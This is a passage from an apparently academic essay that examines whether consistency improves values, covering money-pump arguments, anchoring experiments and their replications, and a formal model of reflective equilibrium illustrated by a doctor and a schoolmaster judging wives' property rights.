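The best-known argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can pay for a series of trades and end up with what they started with. Suppose Ruth prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She lives in New York and would pay $100 for any move she regards as an improvement. She would move to Los Angeles, then to San Francisco, then back to New York, paying $300 in total. In Gustafsson's version, the first two swaps are free and the last has a small price, which still leaves the person worse off.

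A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that this only works on someone who treats each choice as their last. Suppose Ruth knows that the three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the series. She can see that if she reaches San Francisco, she will pay to go on to New York. When someone offers her San Francisco in exchange for Los Angeles, she is therefore really choosing between Los Angeles and New York, and she prefers Los Angeles. So she accepts the first swap and refuses the second, having paid once for a city she prefers to the one she left. Defenders of the argument have designed more complicated series of offers to exploit people who look ahead. Gustafsson also spends a chapter arguing against resolute choice, the policy of sticking to a plan even when one's later preferences favour something else.

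*There are no coherence theorems* disputes more generally that breaking the four conditions exposes people to exploitation. The theorem behind expected utility theory doesn't mention exploitation. Dutch book arguments do, since they describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they concern people's degrees of belief and put no limits on their preferences. Gustafsson claims that there are compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity.

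Even if the money pump works perfectly, it only gives Ruth a reason to change something.

### Repairing a cycle

Reversing any one preference gives her a consistent ranking:

- If she gives up New York over San Francisco, she ranks San Francisco first, then Los Angeles, then New York.
- If she gives up San Francisco over Los Angeles, she ranks Los Angeles first, then New York, then San Francisco.
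- If she gives up Los Angeles over New York, she ranks New York first, then San Francisco, then Los Angeles.

Each repair changes one of Ruth's three preferences, so all three rankings are equally close to what she started with. Each city comes first in one of them and last in another. Ruth also can't avoid the choice by dropping a preference and leaving those two cities unranked. If she drops her preference for Los Angeles over New York, her other two preferences commit her to New York over Los Angeles.

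Ruth has fewer repairs to choose from if she is sure of one preference. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) adapts a standard theory of belief revision to cases where someone accepts a new preference that conflicts with their old ranking. Suppose Ruth had always ranked New York above San Francisco and San Francisco above Los Angeles, but then a winter in Los Angeles convinced her that it beats New York. She keeps the new preference, which rules out the third repair but leaves the other two. The theory describes which results are admissible, but a further rule is needed to select one.

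The obvious further rule is to keep the stronger preferences. Suppose Ruth prefers New York to San Francisco with strength 6, San Francisco to Los Angeles with strength 5, and Los Angeles to New York with strength 1. If she gives up the weakest preference, she ranks New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles last.

Another method uses all three strengths at once. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits such comparisons into a part that fits a consistent ranking and a part that is circular. With three options, the circular part is the average of the strengths, here 4. Subtracting it leaves New York ahead of San Francisco by 2 and San Francisco ahead of Los Angeles by 1. The third comparison becomes 1 − 4 = −3, so New York is now ahead of Los Angeles by 3, the sum of the other two margins. The ranking is the same as before.

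But the two methods can produce different consistent rankings from the same strengths. Suppose Ruth's daughter has a baby in Los Angeles, and Ruth's preference for Los Angeles over New York rises from 1 to 10. One method drops her weakest preference, which is now San Francisco over Los Angeles, and ranks the cities Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco. The other subtracts the circular part, 7, from each strength. This leaves −1 for New York over San Francisco, −2 for San Francisco over Los Angeles and 3 for Los Angeles over New York. Los Angeles still comes first, but San Francisco is now ahead of New York, even though Ruth said she preferred New York with a strength of 6.

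Software designers face the same problem when the facts in a database conflict. *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* (2025) lets users state any preferences between facts. Users also sort their rules into levels of priority, just as Ruth supplies her strengths. One of the paper's methods then removes preferences that form cycles, starting at the lowest level and stopping once no cycle is left. If every preference in a cycle has the same priority, this method removes them all.

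So the strengths of preferences can determine which one to drop, but strengths are inputs too, so Brandt's doubt about confidence also applies to them. Ruth's 6 may come from having lived in both cities, or from hearing her father sneer whenever he mentioned San Francisco.

### A consistent taste for suffering

Unlike cyclic preferences, many bad values contain no contradiction to repair. A simple symmetry argument shows that consistency has little to do with whether values are good.

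Suppose a utility function u describes someone whose preferences meet all four conditions. The average of −u over any lottery is minus the average of u, so a person with utility function −u ranks every pair of options in the opposite order. This reversed ranking also meets all four conditions. Any two options can still be compared, and a chain from best to worst is still a chain when read backwards. Mixing the same third prize into two lotteries still doesn't change which one ranks higher, and an option that lay between two others still lies between them.

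For example, let u be minus the number of hours of pain somebody suffers. One option brings two hours for certain, and the other is a coin toss between no pain and six hours, which averages three. A person who hates suffering compares −2 with −3 and chooses the certain two hours, while a person who loves suffering compares 2 with 3 and chooses the coin toss. Both are consistent, and no cycle of trades would drain either of them of money.

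Anyone who argues that nobody could love suffering, because being unwelcome is part of what suffering is, relies on a claim about the nature of pain as well as on consistency. That claim may be true of one's own pain, but plenty of people have enjoyed the pain of others.

In most people, a liking for cruelty would clash with their other values. A kind man who finds that he enjoys seeing one colleague humiliated will probably resolve the conflict in favour of kindness, because he has much more of it. But resolving conflicts in the same way would lead the man with far-right commitments to drop his weak pull towards equality. When consistency does help, as in Cath's case of a few bad judgments among good ones, it helps because the person already has good values that outweigh the bad judgments.

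### Which errors averaging removes

This suggests a way to calculate how much good consistency can do. Suppose that an official has to decide how many weeks of paid leave new parents should get, and that there is a right answer, 20. She approaches the question in 36 ways. She compares it with sick leave, imagines being the employer, thinks about her own children, and so on, and each time she writes down a number. The numbers differ. Everyone she learned from was too generous about leave, which adds 4 weeks to each of her answers. In addition, each answer has an error of its own, unrelated to the others, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 6 weeks. So each answer is

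20 + 4 + (independent error).

All 36 are answers to one question, so to be consistent she must replace them with a single number. If she wants to change her answers as little as possible, measured by the sum of the squared changes, that number is their average.

Her typical error on a single answer (the root-mean-square error) combines the shared bias with the independent error:

√(4² + 6²) = √52 ≈ 7.2 weeks.

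Averaging 36 independent errors divides their standard deviation by √36, or 6, which cuts it from 6 weeks to 1. The bias is the same in every answer, so it stays at 4. The typical error of the average is

√(4² + 1²) = √17 ≈ 4.1 weeks.

This is a substantial improvement, and she got it without learning anything new about parental leave. But her typical error would never fall below 4 weeks, however many answers she collected. With 3,600 answers instead of 36, it would be about 4.001 weeks. If she had no shared bias, 36 answers would have cut her typical error from 6 weeks to 1, but with a bias of 20 weeks, they would have cut it only from about 20.9 to 20.0.

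Averaging would also make her overconfident, because she can see how much her answers vary but not the bias they share. From the variation she would calculate, with 95 per cent confidence, that her average is within about two weeks of the right answer. If the independent errors follow a bell curve, that range would include the right answer only about 2 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that her 36 answers are independent, apart from the bias, but people seldom start afresh with each answer. If the official makes every later answer match her first, her answers are perfectly consistent, but they all contain the first one's error, and her typical error is still about 7.2 weeks. Whether becoming consistent reduces her error therefore depends on how she does it.

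### Coherent arbitrariness

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports the best-known experiments in which people fit later answers to an arbitrary first one. In one, 55 MBA students saw six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and Belgian chocolates, worth about $70 on average. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each. The students knew that they might have to buy one of the products, depending on their answers.

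Students with high social security numbers would pay more for a keyboard than students with low ones, although the number has nothing to do with the keyboard's value. The fifth with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. For all six products, students in the upper half of the numbers gave values between 57 and 107 per cent higher than students in the lower half. Their preferences were still orderly, with more than 95 per cent valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one.

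Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with only a rough range of acceptable prices. Take a student whose number ends in 25 and who would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine. She has no firm view about $25, but she has to answer and, for whatever reason, she says yes. Her later answers then have to fit that one, so she must value the better wine at more than $25. Someone who remembered all their past choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, however they had made the first choice. The student's first choice resembles the clarinettist's problem with completeness, since she had to produce a comparison she didn't have.

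The remaining experiments used unpleasant experiences, mostly a high-pitched noise played through headphones. Participants heard a sample first, so they knew what they were pricing. In one experiment, 132 people heard 30 seconds of the noise. Some then answered whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, others answered the same question about 50 cents, and the rest answered neither. In each of nine rounds, everyone stated the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of noise, and a computer then drew a random price. Anyone who had asked for less than that price heard the noise and received the computer's price, so participants had nothing to gain by overstating or understating the payment they would accept.

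People who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and people who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, with overall averages of 28, 49 and 66 cents for the three lengths. The gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds.

The order of the noises also mattered in a later version with 90 students and noises ten times as long. Students who priced the 600-second noise first asked $5.16 for it, while those who priced it last, after shorter ones, asked $7.15. Students asked $3.78 for the 100-second noise when it came first and $2.01 when it came last. Each group sensibly asked more for longer noises, but the two groups' prices ended up far apart because they had started from similar prices for very different noises.

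Ariely and colleagues also tested 53 students in a market, where groups of six to eight bid the payment they would accept to hear the noise. Everyone in a group had first considered the same payment, either 10 cents or a dollar. In each round, the three lowest bidders listened and received the fourth-lowest bid, and everyone saw all the bids. Bids moved closer together within each group, but the two kinds of group did not converge. The average payment per noise was 59 cents in the groups that had considered a dollar and 8 cents in those that had considered 10 cents. The students were learning from people who had seen the same irrelevant number, so they came to agree on a biased price.

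In the version with longer noises, the irrelevant number made no detectable difference to how students ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk. They seem to have known roughly how bad the noise was compared with other things without knowing what price to put on it. But an irrelevant number also affected choices that didn't involve money. In another experiment, 59 people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes.

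In a follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely and colleagues ask whether people can always tell if a familiar activity is pleasant or unpleasant. If they can't, an irrelevant cue could even determine whether someone considers an experience good or bad, and their later choices could be equally consistent either way.

### Weaker effects in later experiments

Other researchers have had trouble getting effects this large. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) gave students in a laboratory random numbers from 0 to 99 and asked them to price six similar products. Among the 79 usable participants who stated selling prices, the correlations between number and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the 2003 study, and only one of the six was statistically significant. When 78 others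 stated buying prices, as in the original, the correlations were all close to zero. They also found no effect on the value of simple lotteries. They had changed some details, such as explaining the pricing method as part of the experiment, and they say these changes may explain the difference, but that the original result would then not be very robust.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment as closely as they could with 116 participants in Bologna. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for 25.2 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 19.6. The difference was 29 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent in the original, and one at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four. It also depended on capping answers at 100 cents, as the original experimenters had done, and the two averages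 were practically identical without the cap. Maniadis and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one small experiment, and they report that the original data no longer exist.

In a blog post, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) replied that the Bologna results were too noisy to count as a failed replication, because they were compatible both with no effect and with a percentage effect much larger than the original one. Nearly half the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low number to push them down. The three also reported that Simonsohn gets the effect every year with his own students, and that another team had replicated the product experiment with real purchases.

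The reply is fair about Bologna, but it doesn't explain the near-zero correlations for products in the laboratory. The safest reading is that irrelevant numbers sometimes influence what people say things are worth, and that nobody should count on the threefold differences of 2003. If the weaker results are closer to the truth, people have firmer values for keyboards than the original experiment suggested. Their starting values would then be less arbitrary in this one respect, but consistency would be no better at revealing an arbitrary start. A student whose first price was far too high for some other reason could still price everything else consistently with it.

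### Whether people want to be consistent

The procedure so far assumes that people will want to remove a contradiction once they see it, but they might prefer to keep the conflicting choices and reject the condition those choices violate. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this assumption in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 participants, mainly students at Ohio State University.

Nielsen and Rehbeck began by presenting six rules about choosing between lotteries, including transitivity and independence, as diagrams with coloured circles. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it settle a later choice or to make that choice themselves, with real money at stake. About 85 per cent accepted each rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, the experiment also included reversed versions, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". Only about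 10 per cent accepted these.

Participants then chose between lotteries in 33 problems that the experimenters had picked because people tend to break the rules in them. Accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not, a difference that could easily be chance.

Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. The table shows what they did, along with the results of a later online experiment with 500 people that covered only independence and its reverse.

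| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left inconsistent | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

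This is good evidence that people regard most of their violations of transitivity as mistakes, although 41 violations is a small sample. The evidence is much weaker for independence. Participants in the laboratory left almost half of their violations unchanged, perhaps because the rule is harder to understand or because revising is tiring. Online, people were no more willing to change their choices to fit independence than to fit its reverse, which hardly anyone would defend on reflection, so some may have been following whatever rule they were shown.

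Another online result supports the same conclusion. Participants with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer, were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If independence were plainly a requirement of good reasoning, one would expect more reflective people to favour it more than others do.

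Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, ran a similar test. They showed people inconsistencies in their hypothetical choices and let them reconsider, to get a better measure of their real attitude to risk. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, also let people revise conflicting preferences about rules and gambles. In a 2026 version of the paper, they remark that the existing approaches all involve some "education" or "preaching". That is a reasonable worry when a study measures whether people come to accept the rule.

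Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain after fully understanding the rule and their own choices. By this definition, a revised choice is a correction because the chooser prefers it, whatever anyone else thinks. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not test whether the revised choices were better in any other way, or even whether they were more cautious. Someone with Ruth's preferences who accepted transitivity and revised one preference would have corrected a mistake by this definition, whichever of the three cities she then ranked first.

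## Balancing judgments against general principles

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could change their choices to fit a rule, or drop the rule, but they could not write a better one. Reflective equilibrium lets people revise the rules as well. They collect their judgments about a topic, propose principles that would account for them, look for conflicts, revise the judgments or the principles, and repeat until nothing changes.

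Suppose Nadia thinks it would be wrong to lie to her mother about a diagnosis, right to lie to a burglar about where the jewellery is, and harmless to tell a host that a bad dinner was delicious. She first tries the principle that lying is always wrong, which clashes with her second and third judgments. She changes it to say that lying is wrong when the other person has a right to the truth. This allows the lie to the burglar, but on reflection she thinks her host has a right to an honest answer, so she gives up her judgment about the dinner. All her remaining judgments about lying now fit her principle, so she stops revising.

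Nadia had a good deal of freedom in choosing her three starting judgments, and three others might have led her to a different result. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, accept that nobody can survey all their commitments on a topic and that there is probably no single correct selection to start from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a principle always covers more than one case, but a judgment can be particular or general, so Nadia could also have included a conviction that people should never lie to children.

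She also had a choice of principles. She could have called her three original judgments "principles", and these would have fitted her judgments perfectly because they were the same. Beisbart and Brun say this would not be progress, so they want principles to have other virtues, such as simplicity, wide scope and being easy to apply. These virtues can conflict, and people may weigh them differently.

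Finding conflicts requires facts. In *The playing field of empirical facts*, Cordes (2024) points out that a principle yields a verdict on a case only when someone combines it with beliefs about what happened. If the burglar turns out to be a bailiff with a court order, Nadia's principle may require her to be honest with him, although she hasn't changed her mind about lying.

The method is least definite about whether a judgment or a principle should give way when the two conflict. On Goodman's account, this depends on what people are unwilling to give up. Nadia gave up her judgment about the dinner, but she could have kept it and added an exception for politeness to her principle. The order in which she dealt with the conflicts may also have affected the result, and she could not try every order. When she stopped, she knew that her beliefs fitted together, but not whether another principle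 would have fitted them better.

### A formal model

Critics such as Singer have complained that such a permissive method is of little use. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered by turning the steps into rules a computer can follow. In their model, a topic is a fixed list of claims with known logical connections. A person's commitments are the claims they accept or reject, and they may have no view on others. The commitments can be inconsistent, as long as the person does not accept both a claim and its negation. A theory is a consistent set of claims that serve as principles.

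Three measures determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

- account = 1 − (a/n)²
- systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)²
- faithfulness = 1 − (f/n)²

Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. It depends on the number of claims in the topic, n, and the total penalty, a. The theory incurs a penalty of 1 for each commitment it contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each claim it implies on which the person has no view. Systematicity is higher for theories that derive many claims from few principles. It depends on the number of principles, p, and the number of claims the theory settles, q, which includes the principles themselves. A theory with one principle scores 1, and a theory with none scores 0 by definition.

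Faithfulness measures how close people stay to their initial commitments. The number of these that they have dropped or reversed is f, and new commitments do not add to it. Faithfulness matters because the initial commitments may deserve some credibility, and because a person who could abandon all of them might end up with a theory of something else. Beisbart and Brun remark that a view on which promises have no force could hardly count as a theory of promises.

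Because the formula squares the proportion of misfits, the first misfit lowers the score for account only slightly, and each further one lowers it by more than the last. With seven claims, one misfit lowers the score by 1/49, and three together lower it by 9/49.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

overall score = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues set them at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

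The program starts with the initial commitments and finds the theory that gives the highest overall score. It then holds that theory fixed, finds the commitments that give the highest score, and keeps alternating between the two. If several options tie for best, it keeps the current one if that is among them, and otherwise picks one of them at random. It stops when neither the theory nor the commitments change.

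Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always stops and never lowers the overall score. They call this progress, which it is by the three measures, but none of those measures depends on whether any claim is true.

The computer also considers every possible set of commitments, which people can't do. If a person can accept, reject or leave open each claim, seven claims allow 3⁷ (2,187) possible sets, and 40 claims allow about 12 billion billion. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a more realistic version might allow only one commitment to change at a time.

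### One bad judgment and several

Beisbart and colleagues tried out the model on seven claims with no content, only logical connections. Two of the claims are general and imply or rule out most of the others. The same connections could describe an argument in the schoolmaster's town. One general claim, the freedom principle, would be that every adult should be free to own property and take a job. The other, the authority principle, would be that a husband should own everything the couple has and make his wife's decisions for her. The remaining five claims relate to these two as follows.

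| Claim | Freedom principle | Authority principle |
|---|---|---|
| A widow may own property | implies it | leaves it open |
| A wife may own property | implies it | rules it out |
| A husband may own property | implies it | implies it |
| A wife needs her husband's permission to take a job | rules it out | implies it |
| A husband should cast his wife's vote | leaves it open | implies it |

A doctor in the town thinks that widows, wives and husbands may all own property, and that a wife needs nobody's permission to work. But he thinks that a husband should cast his wife's vote. This one bad judgment is logically connected to his good ones only through the authority principle, which he has no other reason to accept.

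The program first gives the doctor a theory with two principles, the freedom principle and the claim about voting, because together they cover everything he believes. He then accepts what this theory implies, including that the authority principle is false. Next, the program removes the claim about voting from the theory. This lowers account by 1/49 but raises systematicity, which has more weight, by the same amount. The doctor still has a belief about voting, which his theory no longer supports. Dropping it would restore the lost account and lower faithfulness by 1/49. Faithfulness has the least weight, so he drops the belief. He ends up with the freedom principle, everything it implies and no opinion on who should cast a wife's vote.

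This depends on the weights. The table gives the overall score of each of three possible outcomes for his judgment about voting, first with the original weights and then with 0.25 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.40 for faithfulness.

| The judgment about voting | Faithfulness weight 0.10 | Faithfulness weight 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| He drops it | 0.9980 | 0.9918 |
| He keeps it without support | 0.9929 | 0.9949 |
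| He makes it a second principle | 0.9888 | 0.9929 |

With the higher weight on faithfulness, the doctor keeps his bad judgment as an unexplained exception. In general, he drops it only if faithfulness has less weight than both account and systematicity. This bears on Brandt's complaint that the method may be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Beisbart and colleagues reply that whether the method is too conservative depends on the weights, and nobody has settled what those should be.

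The schoolmaster now thinks that a widow may own property. He still thinks that a wife may not own property, that she needs permission to work, and that her husband should cast her vote. He also thinks, like everyone else, that a husband may own property. The authority principle implies all of these judgments except the one about widows.

His case exactly mirrors the doctor's, so every number is the same. The program first puts the authority principle and the claim about widows in his theory, then removes that claim from his theory, and then from his commitments. His final score is 0.9980. If he had adopted the freedom principle instead, he would have had to reverse his judgments about wives' property and jobs. His score would then have been 0.9847 at best, with his view about voting kept as an unexplained exception. By the method's own measures, he was right to give up the claim about widows,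 the one judgment that would have helped the widow next door.

A higher faithfulness weight lets the schoolmaster keep that judgment, just as it let the doctor keep his bad one. Lowering the weight doesn't help. With weights of 0 for faithfulness, 0.4 for account and 0.6 for systematicity, the freedom principle and the authority principle each get a perfect score when paired with matching commitments. He still ends up with the authority principle because the program starts by looking for a theory that fits what he already believes.

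Several bad judgments therefore survive when one principle covers them all, and an isolated judgment is at risk whether it is good or bad. Cath's reassurance that one or two bad judgments tend to drop out applies if the good judgments support one another and nothing supports the bad ones. But an upbringing like the schoolmaster's usually supplies a principle along with the judgments.

The method can also reject a bad principle. In another starting point that Beisbart and colleagues tried, someone accepts the authority principle but also thinks that widows, wives and husbands may all own property. The authority principle contradicts the judgment about wives, and the freedom principle covers all three judgments, so the program replaces the first principle with the second. The three good judgments made this correction possible.

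### Where different starts lead

Three of the four starting points that Beisbart and colleagues describe lead to the same result. In the town, these are the doctor's beliefs, the beliefs of the person who gave up the authority principle, and the three judgments about property alone, and all three lead to the freedom principle and its consequences. This counts against the objection's first premise, that the result depends heavily on the starting point.

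The fourth starting point represents someone who accepts all five claims in the table, and so believes that a wife may own property but needs permission to work. Each principle covers three of these judgments, and adopting either would mean giving up the other two. Both outcomes score the same, so the program chooses between them at random, and the person may end up defending either equal freedom or husbands' authority.

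Reflection can also drive people further apart. The doctor and the schoolmaster began by agreeing on three of the five claims, those about widows, husbands and voting. Afterwards they agree only that a husband may own property, because each has dropped the judgment that fitted the other man's way of thinking. They still disagree about the other two claims, and now about both principles as well.

Beisbart and colleagues also ran larger simulations, mainly to see whether the step-by-step process finds the best available position. From 500 random starting points, it reached a position with the highest possible score 95 per cent of the time. In 75 per cent of those cases, the theory implied every commitment and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium. When they varied the weights at random over another 500 runs, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. So the process usually finds a position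 that no other scores higher than, but this doesn't show that people with different starting points find the same one.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used a formal model and found that reflective equilibrium increases agreement but does not lead everyone to a single result. Freivogel concludes that the method is best understood as a pluralist account of justification, on which different views can be justified for different people. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a whole community. They found it surprisingly hard to get the community down to a small number of equilibria, even when they guaranteed that each member would reach one and put many constraints on how members deliberate. These results are compatible, since people can come to agree more and still hold many different views.

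In *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, Lohse (2024) applies the formal model to the later Rawls's hope for agreement on political principles alone, which requires much less than a single shared morality. In the town, though, the doctor and the schoolmaster share only the claim that husbands may own property, which gives them little basis for a constitution.

Beisbart and Brun do not think that having several possible equilibria is a problem specific to the method. On almost any account of justification, people with different evidence can be justified in believing different things, and even people with the same evidence may face a tie. They draw a comparison with physics, where rival interpretations of quantum mechanics each do better by some standards and worse by others. They may well be right about justification. But if there is a truth about whether wives may own property that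 doesn't depend on anyone's outlook, at most one of the two men has it, even though both have used the method correctly.

### Flawless reasoning from an unreasonable start

Kelly and McGrath make this into an objection. Suppose someone considers it a moral duty to kill a person at random now and then, and this judgment meets Rawls's conditions. He looks for principles that fit it, checks them against his other judgments and makes every adjustment correctly. If his other judgments don't count heavily against it, he will still believe in the duty to kill when he reaches equilibrium. His view is not reasonable, so using the method flawlessly is not enough to make a view reasonable.

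A defender can add that the starting judgments must be reasonable too. The murderous man then fails at the first step. But the method's outcome now depends largely on what makes a starting judgment reasonable, which the method doesn't explain.

Beisbart and Brun think some versions of the objection set too high a standard. No account of justification guarantees truth, and none can perform "epistemic alchemy" by turning arbitrary beliefs into sensible ones. They argue that people can fairly expect the method to lead them to notice and correct commitments that are unjustified given everything they have to go on. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* defends the bolder claim that the method can secure reasonable commitments without strong screening beforehand, and argues that the method is more plausible if it drops even Rawls's mild conditions. In the town example, the bolder claim holds for the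 doctor but not for the schoolmaster.

Beisbart and Brun also observe that bad starting points may prevent someone from ever reaching an equilibrium, which they sum up as "garbage in, nothing out". This must happen sometimes, since people with very confused beliefs may never get them to fit together. But the schoolmaster, whose beliefs were bad but not confused, reaches a full equilibrium after only four revisions.

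Beisbart and Brun's most substantial reply concerns the end state. They agree with the critics that fit alone cannot justify anything, and require that some of the commitments a person finishes with have credibility of their own. If the man's view that random killing is right is supported only by its fit with his other beliefs, and those have no credibility either, his equilibrium doesn't justify it, which is the right verdict. However, Beisbart and Brun leave it to other theories to say which commitments have such credibility, and they assume, without trying to prove it, that fit can raise modest credibility enough for justification. They also think it plausible that a normal person's sense of what is credible tracks actual credibility reasonably well, but whether the schoolmaster's does is in dispute.

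They also deny that the method aims only at truth. Like Elgin, and like Baumberger and Brun in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, they connect it with understanding a subject through a theory. Someone who wants understanding may reasonably accept a slightly less accurate principle if it is much simpler or easier to apply. Understanding also comes in degrees, and Beisbart and Brun point out that even outdated scientific theories can provide some.

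This explains why the model gives so much weight to systematicity, which would be odd if truth were all that mattered. But it offers less protection against bad starting values than it may seem to. Newton's theory of gravity still helps people understand the planets because they move very nearly as it predicts. The schoolmaster's authority principle organises his opinions well, so it would help a visitor understand him, but it helps him understand what husbands and wives owe each other only if it is at least roughly correct.

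Knight accepts that reflective equilibrium is fallible and wants a more thorough version that is wide and radical. He thinks people should consider the full range of moral principles and arguments, take other people's views seriously and seek out experiences that might offset the biases of their upbringing. They should also be free to revise anything, however far this takes them from their initial judgments.

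In the formal model, being radical means giving faithfulness little or no weight. That made no difference in the schoolmaster's case, because he was free to abandon all his judgments but had no reason to. If Knight's version does better, it will be because it is wide.

### What background theories add

The formal model leaves out background theories, so the equilibrium it describes is narrow, but Beisbart and colleagues explain how to widen it. A background theory can add logical connections between claims, or it can be held fixed so that neither the commitments nor the principles may contradict it.

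In a standard example, many people feel that black is more likely after a run of reds on a roulette wheel. Stich and Nisbett objected that such people could adopt a principle that licenses this mistake, find that it fits their judgments and count as justified. Elgin's answer, which Beisbart and Brun adopt, is that people who have good reason to accept probability theory can't keep the principle, because the theory contradicts it. Many people have corrected themselves in this way.

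Probability theory can correct gamblers' feelings about roulette because it doesn't depend on them. People can derive it from simple assumptions and check it by counting how often black follows a run of reds.

A similar correction is possible in the town. Suppose the schoolmaster comes to accept a well-supported theory that rules out the authority principle, perhaps a theory of what could entitle one adult to run another's life, combined with evidence about how well wives manage when they have the chance. With the original weights, the program now takes him to the freedom principle. He accepts that a wife may own property and take a job without permission, and he keeps his judgment about widows. The only remnant of his old outlook is the belief that a husband should cast his wife's vote, which he holds without a supporting principle. He keeps this belief because giving up a third initial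 judgment would lose more in faithfulness than it would gain in account by removing the one unexplained exception.

This is a large improvement, and it took only one background theory. But the theory had to count against the principle that supported his bad judgments, and not every true background theory does. Suppose instead that he learns only that there is no relevant difference between widows and wives, which seems true. He could infer that wives may own property because widows may. But he has several judgments that fit the authority principle and only one in favour of widows, so he infers that widows may not own property because wives may not. Before, he ended up with no opinion about widows, so the new information has made his view of them worse.

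Cordes expects new facts to change people's principles, and regards this openness as an advantage of the method. Sometimes it will be. If the schoolmaster denies wives property because he thinks women can't keep accounts, seeing the widow's ledgers could upset his whole equilibrium. But Cordes also argues that when people are in doubt about the facts, and everything else is equal, they may have a reason to prefer the factual belief that makes their moral views more consistent. This may do no harm if their moral views are sound, but the schoolmaster could use it to go on believing that women can't keep accounts for as long as the evidence is mixed.

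Background theories about his own judgments would help him most. Beisbart and Brun want people to use theories of when intuition, memory or testimony is reliable to decide which commitments to reject. Screening judgments then becomes part of the method, and people can revise the screening rules too. Beisbart and Brun admit that these theories also need justification, which they say must come from another reflective equilibrium. But that equilibrium could just as easily produce a theory that the settled opinion of experienced men is the best guide to family life as it could a better theory.

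Daniels saw part of this danger. He required background theories to draw some of their support from considered judgments other than the ones the principles have to fit, because otherwise the theories would provide no new test of the principles. This stops the schoolmaster from using his views on wives to support a theory of authority and then using that theory to support the same views. He can still base the theory on his views about servants, children and the natural order of society, which he learned from the same people.

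A background theory can also make someone's judgments much worse, in the reverse of the schoolmaster's conversion. Suppose the doctor, who had only one bad judgment, accepts what his medical textbooks say about women's minds, and this rules out the freedom principle. With the original weights, the program moves him to the authority principle. He now believes that a wife may not own property, that she needs permission to work and that her husband should cast her vote. He keeps only the two earlier opinions about women that his new principle allows, one about voting and one about widows, and the one about widows is now an exception he can't explain. He has followed the same steps as the schoolmaster and has the same final score.

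## Adding information, experience and time to reflect

The doctor went wrong because he trusted false textbooks and knew nothing that contradicted them. An obvious remedy is to give people all the relevant facts, let them find out what each option is like, and allow them time to think. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces this idea to John Stuart Mill. On Mill's view, if a person who is fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option is better for her.

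### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

Mill left open how a person becomes fully acquainted with her options. Richard Brandt, who doubted that firm moral convictions deserve trust, wanted to test desires instead. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly calls to mind the available information that bears on a desire, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational if it would fade.

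He set conditions on each part of the procedure:

- Information is available if the science of the day accepts it, or if public evidence and logic support it. Nobody has to know everything.
- A piece of information is relevant only if thinking about it would make a difference to the desire.
- The timing has to let the thought take effect. A drinker should picture the hangover as he reaches for the bottle, not a week later.
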